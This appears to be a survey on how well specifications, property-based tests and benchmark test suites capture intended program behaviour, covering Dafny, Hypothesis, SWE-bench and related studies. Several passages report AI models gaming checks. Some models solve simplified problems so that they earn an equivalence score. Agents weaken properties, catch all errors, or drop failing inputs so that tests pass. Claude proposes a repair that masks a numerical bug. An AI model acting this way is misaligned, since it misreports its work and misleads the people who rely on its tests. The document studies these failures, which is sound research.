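Vempaty and colleagues also tested a stricter system of their own, in which one AI agent writes the specification, another writes the code and a third works on the proof. The system rejects any part of a program whose postcondition doesn't refer to the specification. They took programs translated into Rust in which every part had passed and ran them on tests the system had not seen. On MBPP-Rust, a set of basic exercises, 124 of 1,080 programs (11.48%) failed. On the LeetCode problems in VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed.

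When a verified program gives a wrong answer, the most obvious explanation is a faulty specification. The mistake could also come from the translation into Rust, since the proof covered only the Dafny version, or from the tests or the code that runs them. Vempaty and colleagues therefore treat the two percentages as indirect evidence about the specifications and don't say how many failures each cause explains. The percentages also cover only programs that passed verification; as shares of all attempts, the failures were 5.96% and 3.33%.

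Hidden tests can also miss a bad specification, because a model may write a correct program even when its specification is weak. Of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that passed the hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) also passed a direct check of their preconditions and postconditions. Some of the rest may have failed because their preconditions had to be equivalent to the experts' version. Even so, the result suggests faulty specifications were much more common than the 14.82% failure rate implies.

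### Running the postcondition

Xie and colleagues built Post2Exe to find mistakes in VeriContest's own specifications by testing their postconditions directly. It turns a postcondition into an ordinary program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. Running this program on correct and incorrect input-output pairs is much faster than proving each case.

To make good input-output pairs, a model writes a program that generates inputs, and Verus proves that every input the program can generate meets the precondition. The outputs then come from a reference solution that the competition website has accepted.

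The bad pairs come from three sources. First, a model writes five subtly broken versions of the solution, each with a different kind of mistake, such as an off-by-one error or a forgotten edge case. Xie and colleagues keep only the versions that pass some of the good tests and fail others, because a program that fails everything is too easy to catch. Second, a tool makes small mechanical edits to the solution, such as swapping an operator. Third, if there aren't enough bad pairs, software alters correct outputs, for example by adding 1 or reversing a list. The median problem has 2,610 bad pairs.

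Post2Exe found that 60 of the 854 specifications it could convert were too weak, even though experts had already reviewed them. One was for a problem that asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 and −1 if the number isn't there. The specification also accepted other negative positions, such as −9 and −8, and the reviewers hadn't noticed.

Passing the check is good evidence, but the check will miss some gaps. If a specification accepts a share p of all bad outputs, the chance that it rejects all n bad outputs picked at random is (1 − p)ⁿ. A specification that accepts one bad output in a thousand has about a 7% chance of rejecting all 2,610. In practice the outputs aren't random, and their quality matters more than their number. As Lahiri points out, the altered outputs need to resemble the mistakes that people and AI systems make.

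Post2Exe could not convert the other 152 postconditions, about 15% of the total. Some make claims about an unlimited range of values, which no program can check one by one. Harder problems, whose specifications are also harder for people to read, were more likely to need such claims, so the share that Post2Exe couldn't convert rose from 5.3% for easy LeetCode problems to 18.0% for hard ones. Two experts reviewed the 152 postconditions instead and found 13 that were too weak. They initially agreed on 86% of the postconditions.

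It also needs a solution already known to be correct. Competition problems come with one, but a company that wants new software usually doesn't have one.

### Planting faults

Another way to test a specification is to break the program on purpose and check whether it still verifies. This is called mutation testing, and each broken version is a mutant. If a mutant verifies, the specification doesn't rule out whatever the change did. *MutDafny* (2025), which applies this method to Dafny, includes a verified program that still verifies with an `if` block deleted, even though it then always returns an empty list. The paper also cites a study that found 16 faults in three formally verified distributed systems, some of them due to incorrect or incomplete specifications.

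Planted faults can test the verifier as well. In *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019), a programmer describes verifying a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. The prover returned only yes or no, and the programmer worried that either the prover or the long specification might have a bug. They made 32 faulty versions of the contract and checked that the prover rejected each one, which would have exposed a prover that accepted everything.

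Mutation testing needs no reference answers, but somebody has to interpret the results. A surviving mutant may be harmless, because the change may only slow the program or make it return a different but equally good answer. A rejected mutant can also be misleading, because a change to a loop may break one of its invariants even when the postcondition would have allowed the new output. The specification then looks stronger than it is.

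A more basic limit is that every mutant is a variation on the existing program. If that program does the wrong thing, testing with mutants measures only how well the specification detects departures from the wrong behavior.

### Proving that code and specification match

An ordinary verifier proves that, for every input, the specification allows the code's output. In *VeriEquivBench*, Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026) add a proof that the specification allows no other output. A program that passes both checks receives what they call an equivalence score.

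Suppose a program correctly returns the larger of two numbers a and b, but its postcondition requires only that the result be at least a. For the second proof, Dafny tries to prove that any number satisfying the postcondition equals the program's output. If a is 3 and b is 5, the program returns 5, but the postcondition also allows 3, 4 and 100. The proof fails, which exposes the weak postcondition without test cases or a reference solution.

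Zeng and colleagues applied this method to 50 expert-written examples from an existing Dafny collection. Earlier reviewers had found that about 10% of the specifications were wrong, and Zeng and colleagues used the new method to find nine more examples with ambiguous specifications or faulty code. In three established collections, between 43% and 76% of programs earned the score, depending on the collection.

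Not all of the rest have bad specifications. Dafny may fail to find a proof that exists, and some good specifications allow several answers. For example, the postcondition of the linear search in the previous section accepts any position where the number appears, while the code always returns the first. When searching for 7 in the list [7, 7], the code returns 0, but the specification would also accept 1. The program would earn the score only if someone added a requirement to return the first position, which the user may not care about.

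A more serious problem is that the proofs never involve the user's request. A program that always returns 0, with a postcondition that the result must equal 0, would earn the score whatever the user had asked for. Models found this gap without being told about it. On a set of new problems, GPT-5 had the highest rate of matching code and specifications, at 2.65% with four attempts per problem, and these solutions often solved a simplified version of the problem instead of the one requested. Newer models can write far more proofs, but the score still rewards choosing an easier task.

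Zeng and colleagues deal with this by translating the specification back into English so that the user can compare it with the request. In their experiments, Claude 4 took the user's place. This made the experiments practical to run, but Claude could only guess at the intent that a real user would know.

### Asking about examples

Users who can't read a formal specification may still be able to say whether an example is right. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2022) introduced TiCoder, which is based on this idea. A model writes many candidate programs and many tests for the same request. TiCoder runs every test on every program, chooses a test that some programs pass and others fail, and asks the user whether that test is correct. It then discards the programs that conflict with the answer.

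Suppose a user asks for the shared elements of two lists. TiCoder might ask whether the result for 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should be 2, 2. If the user says no, they clarify that a repeated number should appear only once, which the request didn't specify.

The best question divides the candidates evenly, because either answer then removes about half of them. If p programs pass a test and f fail it, TiCoder scores the test as

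min(p, f) / max(p, f),

which is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the programs agree. With perfect splits, seven questions would be enough to single out one behaviour among a hundred.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried this with 15 programmers, a mix of Microsoft staff and PhD students. Each participant did three short tasks, each with a different assistant. In each task, they had to pick the correct program from five suggestions or say that none was correct. The first assistant only showed all five. The second asked whether two tests should pass or fail, and the third asked for the expected output of each test. Both then removed the suggestions that conflicted with the answers.

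| | No questions | Pass or fail | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Self-reported mental load, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |

The improvement from 40% to 84% and both reductions in mental load were statistically significant, but the improvement to 64% and the differences in time were not.

Some of the mistakes came from the users' own answers. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw the test with 0 filled in agreed that it should pass, but when participants had to supply the answer themselves, half wrote 3. After a wrong answer, TiCoder removes every program that handles the case correctly, which can leave the user with only wrong programs. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore recommend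 letting users skip a question. They also suspect that some participants would have approved the test if it had shown 3. However, in another task the assistant showed two tests with wrong outputs, and every participant rejected them.

It's a promising result from a small study under favourable conditions. The researchers chose tasks for which the model could write useful tests, and they made sure at least one of the five programs would fail them. They also answered questions about the instructions so participants would know what they wanted. Larger experiments used simulated users, who always answer correctly because they consult a reference solution. In the 2022 work, asking one question raised the share of problems solved on the first try from 48% to 70%, and asking five raised it to 85%. Fakhoury and colleagues regard such results as an upper limit on what real users would gain.

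Examples help less when people have to write the specification themselves. *Specification Engineering*, a report by Chechik, Kang and colleagues on a September 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, describes a study by Alcino Cunha and others of students learning the formal language Alloy. When a student's specification was wrong, the software could draw a counterexample, a specific case that the specification handled incorrectly. Of all the hints in the study, only pointing to the exact location of the error improved the students' immediate performance, and none improved what they remembered later. Judging an example is easier than working out which line of a formula caused it.

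Real users may also not yet know what they want. At the same seminar, Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed compared people and AI agents on a project to design search-and-rescue drones. The people kept restating the problem until its meaning settled, and only then formalized it. The agents tended to fix details too early. They produced documents that looked like specifications but didn't function as specifications. Castillo-Effen called these "specifictions". Asking undecided users to approve examples could help, but some of their answers would be decisions they were making for the first time.

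### When code and specification share a misunderstanding

Having one model write both the code and the specification is convenient, but both may then contain the same mistake. For example, Lahiri reports that models asked to "remove duplicates" typically write code that keeps one copy of each number. In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4's specification for a similar request also required one copy of each number, but the people who set that problem had wanted every number that appeared more than once removed entirely.

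If one model had written both the specification and the code, the verifier would have accepted the code, because it does what the specification requires. A proof of equivalence could also have succeeded. If a planted fault had made the program drop the repeated numbers altogether, the program would have done what the user wanted, but the verifier would have rejected it. TiCoder might not have helped either, because it asks about cases where the candidate programs disagree, and there would be none if every candidate had misread the request in the same way.

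Participants in the Dagstuhl seminar raised this concern about bias and, as Chechik and colleagues report, wanted different models to cross-check each other's work. A second model should catch many accidental slips, since two models are unlikely to omit the same clause by chance. It is less likely to help with "remove duplicates", where the problem is in the request. Keeping one copy is a common reading of those words, and a second model, or a human programmer who didn't ask for clarification, could easily choose it too.

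An example from the user does not depend on how anyone reads the request. If the user says that 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 should become 1, 3, 4, both the code and the specification fail the test. In the 2024 experiment, the reviewers could compare GPT-4's specification with the problem's original tests, and they correctly marked the specification as wrong.

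## Property-based tests

An example from the user, such as 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 becoming 1, 3, 4, tests a program on only one list. In a property-based test, a person or an AI model writes a general rule, and the computer generates many inputs to test it. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduced the method with a tool of about 300 lines for the programming language Haskell. Programmers have since built similar tools for many other languages, including Hypothesis for Python.

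Suppose a programmer writes a function `encode` that shortens text by counting repeated characters, so that "aaab" becomes "3a1b", and a function `decode` that reverses it. Decoding an encoded text should return the original. In Hypothesis, the test looks like this:

```
@given(st.text())
def test_round_trip(s):
    assert decode(encode(s)) == s
```

The generator, `st.text()`, produces random texts. The last line is the property, the rule that should hold for every text. Hypothesis runs the test on one text after another and looks for a counterexample. These two functions work for letters but not for digits. The text "7" becomes "17", which `decode` reads as the number 17 with no character after it.

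The first counterexample might be forty characters long, with one digit among irrelevant symbols. Hypothesis therefore shrinks it by removing or simplifying characters, rerunning the test after each change, and keeping the change only if the test still fails. The result should be a single digit such as "0", which makes the cause much easier to see. The original QuickCheck started with small inputs and gradually increased their size, which also made a small counterexample more likely.

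Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, define the method formally. Let f be a program, pre its precondition and P the property. The test approximates the claim

for all x, if pre(x) then P(x, f(x))

by checking it on a sample of inputs. A verifier like Dafny would have to prove the same claim for every input.

A counterexample shows that the program and the property disagree, but the mistake can be in either. Claessen and Hughes give an example about reversing two lists joined together. The result should be the second list reversed, followed by the first list reversed. If the programmer forgets to swap the order when writing the property, QuickCheck might report a failure on its first test, with the lists [2] and [−2, 1]. The program correctly returns [1, −2, 2], but the faulty property requires [2, 1, −2].

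### Kinds of property

Naziri and colleagues had an AI agent write tests for ten large programs, including databases and compilers. AI models then labelled 500 of the tests by what each one mainly checked. About 92% of those tests checked one of four kinds of property, and most of the rest checked that a program rejected invalid input.

| Kind of property | What should be true | Example | Share of tests |
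|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Every output meets a certain condition | A sorted list is in ascending order | 47.5% |
| Relation between two runs | Changing the input in a known way has a known effect on the output | sin(π − x) = sin(x) | 21.3% |
| Agreement with another program | A simpler or independent program gives the same answer | A database replaces text the same way Python does | 19.3% |
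| Round trip | Undoing an operation returns the original | `decode(encode(s)) == s` | 3.5% |

These properties are useful because you can check them without knowing the right output in advance. For example, a computer can check that a sine function gives the same result for 1.3 and π − 1.3, apart from rounding. Properties also help when there is no single right output, as with a language model's response to a prompt. Naziri and colleagues' agent tested two engines that run language models for many users at once. A response shouldn't depend on which other requests the engine is handling, so the agent compared runs that differed only in those requests.

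A single property can be a weak test. For example, a function that always returns 0 satisfies the sine rule. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues) illustrates the method with a sorting test that checks only for ascending order, so the program that GenProg "repaired" to return an empty list would pass.

A combination of properties sometimes specifies a function completely. Reversing a list twice should return the original, but a function that returns every list unchanged also passes that test. Claessen and Hughes point out that only list reversal satisfies two other rules: a list with one item is its own reverse, and the reverse of two joined lists is the reverse of the second followed by the reverse of the first.

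### The chance of finding a fault

Suppose a fraction p of the inputs from a generator trigger a fault. As in the earlier calculation for weak specifications, n independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If one input in a thousand triggers the fault, 100 inputs have about a 9.5% chance of finding it. With 1,000 inputs the chance is 63%, and with 3,000 it is 95%. If a fraction p of inputs triggers the fault, a 95% chance of finding it takes about 3/p inputs.

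According to Hypothesis' *Configuring test settings*, the default is 100 inputs, which is enough to find common faults but not rare ones. Hypothesis' developers have seen it find new bugs in SymPy, an algebra library, after several million inputs. The formula is only a guide for Hypothesis because it does not choose its inputs independently. For example, it tends to try extreme values because programs often fail on them.

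The fraction p depends on the generator as well as the fault. If a better generator raises p from 0.001 to 0.05, 100 inputs have a 99.4% chance of finding the fault. The old generator would need about 5,100 inputs for the same chance.

Claessen and Hughes show how easily a generator can go wrong. They tested a function that inserts a number into an ordered list, using random lists and discarding any that weren't in order. QuickCheck reported 100 successful tests, but 49 of them used an empty list and 32 used a list with one item. Only one used a list of five items, and none used a longer list. Every list with zero or one item is in order, but only half of random two-item lists are, and the share falls as lists get longer. If the function failed only on lists of five or more items, each test would have about a 1% chance of exposing the fault, and 100 tests would miss it more than a third of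 the time. Claessen and Hughes solved this with a generator that produces only ordered lists.

Naziri and colleagues describe an agent testing a function in the database PostgreSQL that looks up a value in a range of sorted rows. The agent's generator chose the sorting keys from only five numbers and a blank, so rows often tied, and the test found a fault that involved tied rows. Ties would have been extremely rare if the generator had chosen keys evenly from all 32-bit numbers.

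### Planted bugs

Researchers can measure how many bugs a test misses only if they know where the bugs are. In *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and divided the bugs into 100 problems. Each bug violates a documented rule, is missed by the library's existing tests, and was designed so that generic random inputs would rarely trigger it. An AI agent receives the library and its documentation and writes tests. A test finds a bug if it fails on the faulty library and passes once that bug is removed.

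When the prompt asked for Hypothesis tests of everything in the documentation, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found an average of 83.4% of the bugs in each problem, and the weakest, Grok 4.1 Fast, found 42.1%. Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model, found 81.2% with that prompt. It found only 39.3% when the prompt just asked for a failing test, because it usually stopped after finding one bug.

Most of the misses came from the generators. In a sample of failed attempts with Hypothesis, 31% failed because they discarded the inputs that would have triggered the bug, and another 31% because they drew values from the wrong range. One bug appeared only when two values were equal, and Sonnet 4.6's test discarded every such case. This made p zero, so no number of inputs would have found the bug. Another test drew a cache's expiry times from all integers, so it was very unlikely to reach the exact second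 at which the fault appeared.

The 83% figure doesn't estimate how many real bugs an agent would find. Jing and colleagues chose only bugs that property-based tests can detect, which leaves out many faults involving networks or screens. They also dropped or redesigned any problem that both Sonnet 4.6 and another model solved completely in a trial run.

### The case of numpy.random.wald

NumPy is Python's main library for numerical work. Its function `numpy.random.wald` draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, which engineers use to model the reliability of equipment. The distribution has two parameters, a mean and a scale, which must both be positive. NumPy's documentation gives the probability density at x as

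P(x) = √(scale / (2πx³)) · exp(−scale · (x − mean)² / (2 · mean² · x)).

The distribution is defined only for positive x, so every number the function returns should be positive.

Anthropic's *Property-Based Testing* reproduces a run from September 2025 in which Claude tested this function. Claude read the documentation and the existing tests, then listed properties the function should have, such as returning only positive numbers and returning as many as the user asked for. It wrote a Hypothesis test for the first property, with means and scales between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁶. Hypothesis reported a failure with a mean of 265,150 and a scale of 1/256. To confirm the failure, Claude drew ten numbers with those parameters, and the first was 0. In an August run with means of at least 100 million, Claude had also found negative numbers.

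Maaz and colleagues traced the problem to catastrophic cancellation, a loss of accuracy when a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers. For example, a computer using 64-bit floating-point arithmetic that adds 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracts 10¹⁶ gets 0 instead of 1, because it can't store the extra 1.

Claude also suggested repairs. In August, it proposed replacing any negative result with 0, which would have passed the August test but failed the September test, which required positive numbers. In September, it proposed replacing any result that was too low with a tiny positive number, which would have passed both tests but left the inaccurate calculation in place. Maaz and colleagues instead rewrote the calculation, reducing the relative error by nearly ten orders of magnitude, and NumPy included their fix in version 2.3.4. Testing for positive results exposed the bug but couldn't show that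 a repair was correct, because a positive result can still be inaccurate.

### Who decides what was intended

Samples from a Wald distribution are positive by mathematical definition, so nobody had to ask NumPy's developers whether they should be. Most software has no such definition, so an AI model has to infer the intended behaviour from names, comments and documentation.

For *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), Maaz and colleagues ran an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 on 100 Python packages. They chose 30 well-known packages by hand and drew the other 70 at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. They told the agent to test only behavior stated explicitly in the code, check each failure for signs of a false alarm, and report the failures that appeared to be real bugs. It produced 984 reports at an average cost of $5.56 per report.

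Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports and concluded that 56% described real bugs, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 70%. They considered 32% worth sending to the developers. They had excluded the fifth of reports that Claude scored lowest, so the share of real bugs among all 984 was probably lower. Their first judgments often differed, and they reached the final figures by discussion. Their initial agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

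Claude then ranked all the reports with improved criteria. Of the 21 with the top score, 18 (86%) were real bugs. Ranking can therefore save people a lot of reading, but someone still has to judge each report. In later work, Maaz and colleagues paid three experts to review the most serious reports, which took an average of an hour per bug.

The researchers, like the agent, mistook one false alarm for a real bug. The Python library dateutil has a function that calculates the date of Easter, and the agent tested whether the date always fell on a Sunday in March or April. For the year 2480, one method returned April 19, a Friday in Python's calendar, and another returned May 5. The researchers reported this to dateutil's maintainers, who replied that the function was working as intended.

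According to its documentation, dateutil's *easter* has one method that gives the date in the Julian calendar and another that converts it to the Gregorian calendar. By 2480 the calendars will be 16 days apart, so the Julian April 19 is the same day as the Gregorian May 5, a Sunday. Python had calculated the weekday as if both dates were Gregorian. The agent was also wrong to rule out May, because Orthodox Easter can fall then.

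The agent also tested `LookupDict`, a class in the requests library. The class doesn't behave like a Python dictionary, although its name and code suggest that it should. A maintainer had already explained in 2022 that it wasn't meant to behave like one. Maaz and colleagues conclude that when code depends on an unstated assumption, only its maintainers can decide which property is right.

That seems correct for false alarms like `LookupDict`, but a closer reading of the documentation would have prevented the Easter mistake. Better models should make fewer such mistakes, but they still can't read a decision that nobody wrote down.

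An agent can also revise a property after a false alarm. *PropGen* (2026) describes a system that writes properties for mobile apps. Of the 127 properties that raised false alarms, the system corrected 118, mostly by changing when the property applied or what result it expected. It misdiagnosed the cause in five of the other nine cases, and in the remaining four its changes moved the property away from what the test was supposed to check. Automatic revision is risky because an agent can also stop an alarm by weakening a correct property until the program passes.

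### Ten large programs

Naziri and colleagues tested Maaz and colleagues' agent, using the newer Claude Opus 5, on software far more complicated than most Python libraries. They chose two programs in each of five areas: databases, compilers, system software, machine learning libraries and engines that run language models. Many of these programs take input written in a particular language, so the generator has to produce valid database queries or C++ programs.

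The researchers sent the developers 180 bug reports. By the time of the paper, the developers had confirmed 109, rejected 3 and not yet answered the other 68. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, so 65 were new. Only 24 of the 180 reports were about crashes, hangs or uncaught errors. The rest were about wrong results, which a tester can detect only by knowing something about what the result should be.

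One of these bugs was in cronie, a program that runs jobs on a schedule. In its notation, `*/2` in the weekday field means every second day starting from Sunday, so the job should never run on a Monday. The agent wrote a 92-line Python model of the scheduling rules and compared its output with cronie's list of upcoming times. When the period covered by the list began on a Sunday, cronie wrongly included midnight on Monday.

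The tests often raised false alarms, even though developers rejected few reports. In a separate sample of 30 test failures, the researchers judged only 9 to be real bugs. Most false alarms never reached the developers because an AI agent discarded the failures it considered false alarms, and the researchers read each remaining case they wanted to report and reproduced it on a current version of the program before sending it.

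### What a passing test shows

A fault that affects 3% of the generator's inputs has about a 95% chance of appearing in a test of 100 independent inputs. Passing the test is therefore evidence against such a fault, but it gives little evidence against rarer ones. The 3% applies only to generated inputs. Users may supply very different ones, and an attacker may look for the one input in a billion that causes a failure.

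Some tests can't detect a fault even when they run an input that triggers it. The PostgreSQL test discards any query that the database rejects, so it would miss a fault that made the database reject valid queries. Maaz and colleagues describe a test that passed because the agent had wrapped all of it in code that catches errors. When the agent noticed and removed that code, the test failed and revealed a bug. The Easter test printed in their paper has the same flaw. It catches every exception, including those raised by its own checks, so it would pass whatever dates the function returned.

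A property can also copy a mistake from the code. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of $50 or more, but its program requires more than $50. A model that infers the rule from the program will write a property with the same mistake, and the program will pass. Naziri and colleagues found that the agent drew 78% of its properties from documentation and 14% from code. The share from code was 38% for the engines that run language models, so this risk was greater there.

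A test can also miss a fault when the program under test supplies the expected answer. In one PBT-Bench problem, a model tested a calendar library by having the library read back a file it had written, but the bug was in the file-reading code that the check relied on. A round-trip test has a similar weakness, because it passes if the encoder and decoder have matching errors.

An agent's final tests may not cover a failure that the agent has already found. While testing a function in the machine learning library PyTorch, Naziri and colleagues' agent reported that some calls failed, but the final version of its test no longer generated those calls, so someone who kept only the test would see it pass. The researchers recommend that agents record which inputs they exclude.

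Some behaviour is hard to test because the program doesn't show it. Cronie's manual explains which lines of a schedule file are settings and which are jobs, but cronie doesn't report how it has interpreted a particular line. Cronie allows at most 1,000 settings, so the agent checked indirectly by writing a file with 1,000 settings followed by the line in question. An error meant that cronie had read the line as another setting, and if cronie accepted the file, it had read the line as a job.

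## Test suites compared with reviewers' judgment

Many benchmarks for AI programmers use a fixed test suite as the specification. The suite lists inputs and expected results, and a program that passes every test counts as correct. Experienced programmers can also read the program and decide whether they would use it. Researchers have scored the same work both ways, which makes it possible to measure how far the test results differ from the programmers' judgment.

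### From an issue to a set of tests

SWE-bench, released in 2023, asks AI models to fix real problems in 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts with an issue, a report of a bug or a missing feature, that the project has already dealt with. The fix arrived as a pull request, a proposed change to the project's code, and came with tests. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the benchmark runs two kinds of test:

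- tests that fail on the old code and pass once someone has fixed the issue, and
- regression tests, which pass both before and after the fix and show that it hasn't broken anything else.

The model sees the issue and the old code but not the tests. Its change to the code, called a patch, succeeds only if every test passes.

The programmers who wrote these tests wanted to confirm that their own fixes worked, not to separate every correct fix from every incorrect one. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The task was to change how Django passes a password to a database program, using a function that accepts only text. The original fix converts the password to text first. But the test used only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 AI patches without the conversion passed. They would fail if someone's password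 were stored as a number.

### What reviewers reject

*Research Update* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared test results with human review on 18 issues from two software projects. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to fix each issue. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests in 38% (±19 points) of its attempts. METR's researchers read 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. They estimated that the four passing patches needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time the original fixes took.

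METR sorted the faults into five kinds. Some are easy to check for mechanically, and others are not.

| Fault | Test-passing patches with this fault | What a further check could find |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 1 of 4 | Wrong results, once someone has written a test for the case |
| Too few tests | 4 of 4 | Code that no test runs, or planted faults that no test detects |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 3 of 4 | Missing documentation, but not unclear documentation |
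| Formatting, style-rule or type errors | 3 of 4 | Nearly all of them, using existing tools |
| Code that is verbose, brittle or hard to maintain | 2 of 4 | Rough signs, such as very long functions |

The 11 patches that failed the tests had similar rates of every fault except the first. In this small sample, passing the tests was a weak indicator of whether a patch was otherwise fit to use.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a larger study, had four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 AI patches for 95 issues. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and most had passed the benchmark's tests. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, without telling the maintainers who had written each patch. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches.

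METR treated that 68% as a measure of noise and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. A model whose patches the maintainers accepted for 34% of issues would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers were on average 24 percentage points lower than their scores from tests, compared with 35 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

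The 68% baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so it could easily be off by ten points, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. But an error of that size wouldn't explain the gap. The two differences imply average scores of about 58% from tests and 23% from maintainers before adjustment, so the baseline would have to be about 40% for the gap to disappear.

The maintainers rejected patches mainly for not fixing the issue, breaking other code, or being poorly written. More tests could catch many patches with either of the first two problems. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that scores were noticeably too high when the benchmark ignored test files that the original pull request hadn't changed. Running all the relevant tests is an easy improvement that would catch more patches that break other code.

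Poor code quality is harder to test for, and it mattered more as models improved. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on many issues that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches, because many of the patches that newly passed worked but were badly written. A style checker can enforce a project's formatting rules but can't check whether the next programmer will understand the code. Disagreement among maintainers also limits how closely any mechanical check can match their judgment.

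The study's result is mainly a warning against reading a test score as the share of real issues that a model can resolve. It doesn't show that AI models are unable to satisfy maintainers. The agents had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, and METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. Newer models may also do better.

### Tests that reject correct work

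Tests can also be too strong. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove such tests from SWE-bench by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on this version too. At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of those problems.

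In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required the fix to be written in a particular way. One issue was a request for Pylint, a code-checking tool, to include Python's type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't mentioned in the issue. A working fix that uses another name fails before the tests check its behavior.

In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description didn't ask for. A pull request for the algebra library SymPy had fixed three issues, but the benchmark's description mentions only one. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

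The 59.4% applies only to problems that OpenAI chose because o3 found them difficult. That share is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A programmer whose fixes were all correct, but who had never seen the original fixes, might therefore score no higher than about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

A model can pass tests that are too strict if it remembers the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue didn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django. Such tests therefore made the benchmark partly measure what models had seen in training.

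METR found much less of this problem. Its maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and they found a patch worth merging for only one of those issues. The sample was small and non-random, and the issues weren't chosen for difficulty. OpenAI and METR also used different standards. If a working but messy patch failed a test because it used the wrong function name, OpenAI would count the test as faulty, but METR wouldn't, because a maintainer would have rejected the patch anyway.

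### Whether stronger tests converge

Researchers have repeatedly strengthened these test suites. HumanEval+ (2023) has 80 times as many tests as the original HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises from 2021. For SWE-bench, *UTBoost* (2025) used AI to write extra tests and repaired the program that reads the test results. These changes exposed 169 incorrect patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified and 176 that had passed SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench.

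Yu and colleagues then built a system that strengthens the tests in two steps. It first finds the code that a fix affects and writes tests for any part that the existing tests don't run. An AI model then writes patches that pass the tests but are subtly wrong, and the system adds tests to reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches (19.8%) that had passed the original ones. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. UTBoost's tests had rejected only 105 of the same patches, so the small number of faults it found was poor evidence that few remained.

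Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 suites by hand and found 53 with new tests that depended on details of the original fix and could reject a valid alternative. They corrected these before calculating the results above.

Adding a test can only shrink the set of programs that a suite accepts. It may exclude a wrong program, but it can't restore a correct one that an earlier test excluded. Adding tests brings a suite closer to the intended behavior only if each new test is correct and someone loosens the old tests that are too strict. Both steps require knowing what the program should do in every disputed case.

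Correct behavior is easiest to determine when the task comes with a precise description. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) had AI agents write difficult tests for problems from AtCoder, a programming competition site, and found bugs in programs that had passed the official tests. The problem statement specifies which inputs are allowed, and several independent accepted solutions can supply the expected output. A software issue of a few sentences often specifies much less. A new test may then require behavior that the issue left open, which makes the suite stricter but no more faithful to the request.

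Faulty tests are also easy to mistake for faulty programs. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the checks for a new benchmark. Of these, 24 made the checks reject correct work and 2 made them accept incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the AI model. They recommend examining the benchmark whenever several separately written programs agree with each other but not with the expected answer. Such agreement is a useful signal, although the programs could all be based on the same misreading of the task.

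So far, replacing the benchmark hasn't solved the problem. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation that July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents working with a researcher had judged 200 of the tasks (27.4%) to be broken, and human engineers had judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. Some tests were too strict and others too weak, and some task descriptions left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour. The engineers named weak tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

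An independent audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are unsolvable. The benchmark's tasks are harder than those in SWE-bench Verified, but its tests are no better. When Yu and colleagues applied their method to a sample from SWE-bench Pro, scores fell by an average of 16 points, about as much as on SWE-bench Verified.

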